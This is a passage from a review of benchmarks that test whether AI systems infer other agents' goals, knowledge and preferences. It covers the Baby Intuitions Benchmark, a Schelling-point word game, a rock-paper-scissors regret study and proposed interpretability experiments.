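Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021) adapted experiments on infants into the Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB), which tests whether machines can infer an agent's goals and preferences. Simple shapes move around a grid that the system sees from above. Each episode has eight introductory clips and then a final clip that either fits the agent's earlier behaviour or doesn't. Infants would look longer at an ending that doesn't fit, and a program should make a larger prediction error on it. Guessing would score 50%.

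Gandhi and colleagues tested three neural networks trained on a separate set of simpler episodes. Tan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022) later tested a Bayesian model in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*.

| What the system should expect | Best neural network | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|
| An agent seeks the object it chose before, even in a new place | 48.3% | 99.7% |
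| A new agent need not share the first agent's preference | 50.3% | 99.2% |
| An agent may take another object if barriers surround its favourite | 81.6% | 99.7% |
| An agent fetches a key only when it needs one to reach its goal | 79.9% | 98.5% |
| An agent takes an efficient path, unless it has behaved inefficiently before | 88.8% | 96.0% |

On the first task, two of the networks usually predicted that the agent would go to whichever object was closer. The third seemed to have learned that the agent preferred a place.

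For each agent, Tan and colleagues' model learns θ, the probability that the agent will choose each object, and β, how efficiently the agent moves. It then uses the exponential rule from inverse planning, with β in place of α. Suppose the model starts with a weight of one for each of two objects, one red and one blue, and the agent goes to the blue one in all eight clips. The probability that the agent will choose blue again is (1 + 8) / (2 + 8), or 0.9. When a new agent appears, the probability returns to 0.5.

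None of the five tasks varies what the agent knows. The whole grid is visible throughout, and the barriers in the third task change only what the agent can reach. A system could therefore get a perfect score by interpreting every action using the true state of the world. Gandhi and colleagues say that they test only the understanding of intentions, and they call a benchmark for perceptions and beliefs a natural extension.

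The Bayesian model would need little change to handle the apple scene. When an object is out of reach, the model removes it from the agent's options and rescales the remaining probabilities. If it also removed objects the agent did not know about, it would treat the woman's choice of the apple as certain, and therefore as no evidence of her tastes. This change would require adding a record of what each agent knows. The present model assumes that an agent always knows what it cannot reach, so it would misinterpret the behaviour of an agent that set off for its favourite object without realising that the way was blocked.

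Gelpí and colleagues' restaurant task comes closer to the access test, because the agent discovers what is open as it walks. In a second study, they compared each method's estimates with an exact Bayesian answer on ten routes, which can show whether the estimates change too much or too little. However, the routes also differed in which restaurants were open or where the agent went, so this study does not isolate the effect of what the agent had seen either.

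### Choosing the same word

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, July 2026) varies what agents know while keeping the options the same. In the test, two copies of a model tried to choose the same word from a list without communicating. To succeed, they needed a Schelling point, an option that stands out to both players as the one the other is likely to choose. In one game, the players were a tailor and a surgeon, and the words were "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches".

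| What the players know | Expected word | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | Stitches | It suits both professions |
| The tailor knows the partner is a surgeon, but the surgeon knows nothing about the tailor | Scalpel | The surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring, and the tailor can foresee this |
| Neither knows the other's profession | Bicycle | It does not depend on either profession |

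The prompts told both players who knew what. Fourteen models each played ten such scenarios under the three conditions, with three kinds of prompt. These instructed the model to answer immediately, to reason step by step, or to consider what the other player knew.

Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word nearly every time in the first two conditions. When only one player knew the other's profession, most models succeeded in about 20% to 30% of games. They usually failed because the player who knew more did not account for what the other didn't know. When neither player knew, most models succeeded in 10% to 30% of games with the prompt about the other player's knowledge and almost never with the other two prompts. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro had trouble without that prompt. Most failures in this condition were egocentric, meaning that at least one player chose the word for its own profession.

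These percentages are imprecise, because each combination of model, condition and prompt had only ten games. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios and judged the models' reasoning, which may have favoured it. There is no human comparison. The expected answer in the last condition is also debatable. A tailor who sees "scalpel" and "stitches" on the list might reasonably infer that the other player is a surgeon and choose "stitches", though this reasoning would not justify choosing "fabric".

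The game tests whether a model keeps its own knowledge separate from its partner's, which it must also do to infer another agent's goals. But both players know from the start that they want to match, so neither has to infer what the other wants.

### Separating the operations a question requires

A wrong answer to a goal question could come from misreading the story, losing track of the objects, or reasoning badly about what someone believed. Yi and colleagues built PDDL-Mind partly to tell these failures apart. They sampled the errors a model still made when given PDDL-Mind's record of events, and estimate that faulty reasoning about beliefs and alternatives would still cause wrong answers to about 8% of the questions on MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM. They advise designers to run their benchmarks with and without such a record to find out how much of the difficulty lies in following events.

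For goal inference, the record should be split into two lists, one of where everything was at each moment and one of what the woman had seen. The tester could give the system the story alone, then add the first list, then the second. If only the second list helps, the system's difficulty is in working out what she had seen. If the system still answers 0.9 when that list states that she never saw the cake, it cannot use what she knew to infer her preference, or does not try. PDDL-Mind puts both kinds of information in one record, which cannot separate these cases.

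### Predicting an agent and adapting to it

All of these tests could miss a system that answers questions well but acts badly. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that most theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models are broken for this reason. They call the ability to predict another agent's behaviour literal theory of mind, and the ability to respond well to it functional theory of mind. We can usually assume that a person who predicts an opponent's next move will use the prediction, but Riemer and colleagues argue that we can't assume this about language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, calls this difference a "knowing-doing gap".

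They measured functional theory of mind by regret, the reward a player misses by not making the best response:

Regret per round = (1 / T) × Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

T is the number of rounds, rₜ is the reward the player earned in round t, and r*ₜ is the reward the best possible player would have earned in that round. In the simplest experiment, the models played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win was worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The best possible player would earn 1 per round and a player who chose at random would average 0, so the random player's regret would average 1 per round.

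| Player | Opponent's moves predicted | Regret if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

Llama-2 70B almost always predicted its opponent's next move correctly but played hardly better than chance. The distilled DeepSeek model, which was trained to reason before answering, played very well but predicted badly. Against opponents that responded to earlier moves, its regret rose to 0.91. These are old models, so the table is better evidence that a model can have one of these abilities without the other than that this happens in current systems.

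The argument supports adding tests of action, but not dropping controlled questions. Riemer and colleagues accept that prediction is enough when an AI system only informs the people who make the decisions. A game score also combines many abilities. When they told Llama-3 70B the opponent's actual next move, it still had a regret of 0.24, so its remaining errors did not come from misunderstanding the opponent. The simple program did well at both tasks by counting moves and learning which responses scored well, without needing to consider what its opponent knew. A good game score therefore does not establish that a player took the other's perspective. The access test is better suited to this because it changes what information the other agent has.

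The access test can also include an action. Suppose an assistant can bring the woman an apple, bring her cake, or ask which she would like. The right food scores 1 point and the wrong food 0. Asking always leads to the right food but loses 0.2 points for the interruption. If the probability that she prefers apples is 0.9, the assistant should bring an apple, which scores 0.9 on average, compared with 0.8 for asking. If the probability is 0.5, the assistant should ask, because bringing either food scores only 0.5 on average. The right actions in the three versions are therefore to bring an apple, ask, and bring an apple. An assistant that brings an apple without asking in the second version has a regret of 0.3. The tester should run this in a different session from the questions about her knowledge and tastes, since the Director Task results show that answering such a question can change what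 a model does next.

### What internal evidence would add

Hu and colleagues distinguish a model that gives the same answers as people from one that also reaches them by the same kind of computation. A model that only matches people's answers may fail on unfamiliar cases, like Ullman's machine that has memorised its multiplication. Testing in new settings can reveal such failures, but no tester can try every setting. Evidence about a system's internal workings could help predict how it will perform in untested settings.

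The proposed experiment on Liam's belief about the radish could be extended to goals. In the second version of the apple story, a researcher would change the activations that encode whether the woman knows about the cake to indicate that she does. If the system infers her preference from her knowledge, its answer should rise from 0.5 towards 0.9, and the opposite change in the first version should lower it to 0.5. If a change affected the system's answer about her knowledge but not its answer about her preference, the system would be representing her perspective without using it to infer what she wants.

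*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) distinguishes an agent's belief about its surroundings, its preferences over outcomes, and the mechanism that turns both into an action. It studies a language model moving through a text-based grid world, where the researchers know the best action at each step. Targeted edits affected easily decoded hidden representations much less than their decodability might suggest. The study covers only the model's own beliefs, so repeating the experiment on beliefs the model attributes to another agent would be a closer test of perspective-taking.

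Hu and colleagues caution that researchers using internal methods still need a definition, because they have to decide what to look for. Inverse planning models have separate variables for what an agent perceives, believes and wants, which are candidates to look for, and can be used to predict how a change in one should affect the others. Outside researchers can look for these variables only in models whose weights they can inspect, so for most of the strongest current systems they have to rely on behaviour.
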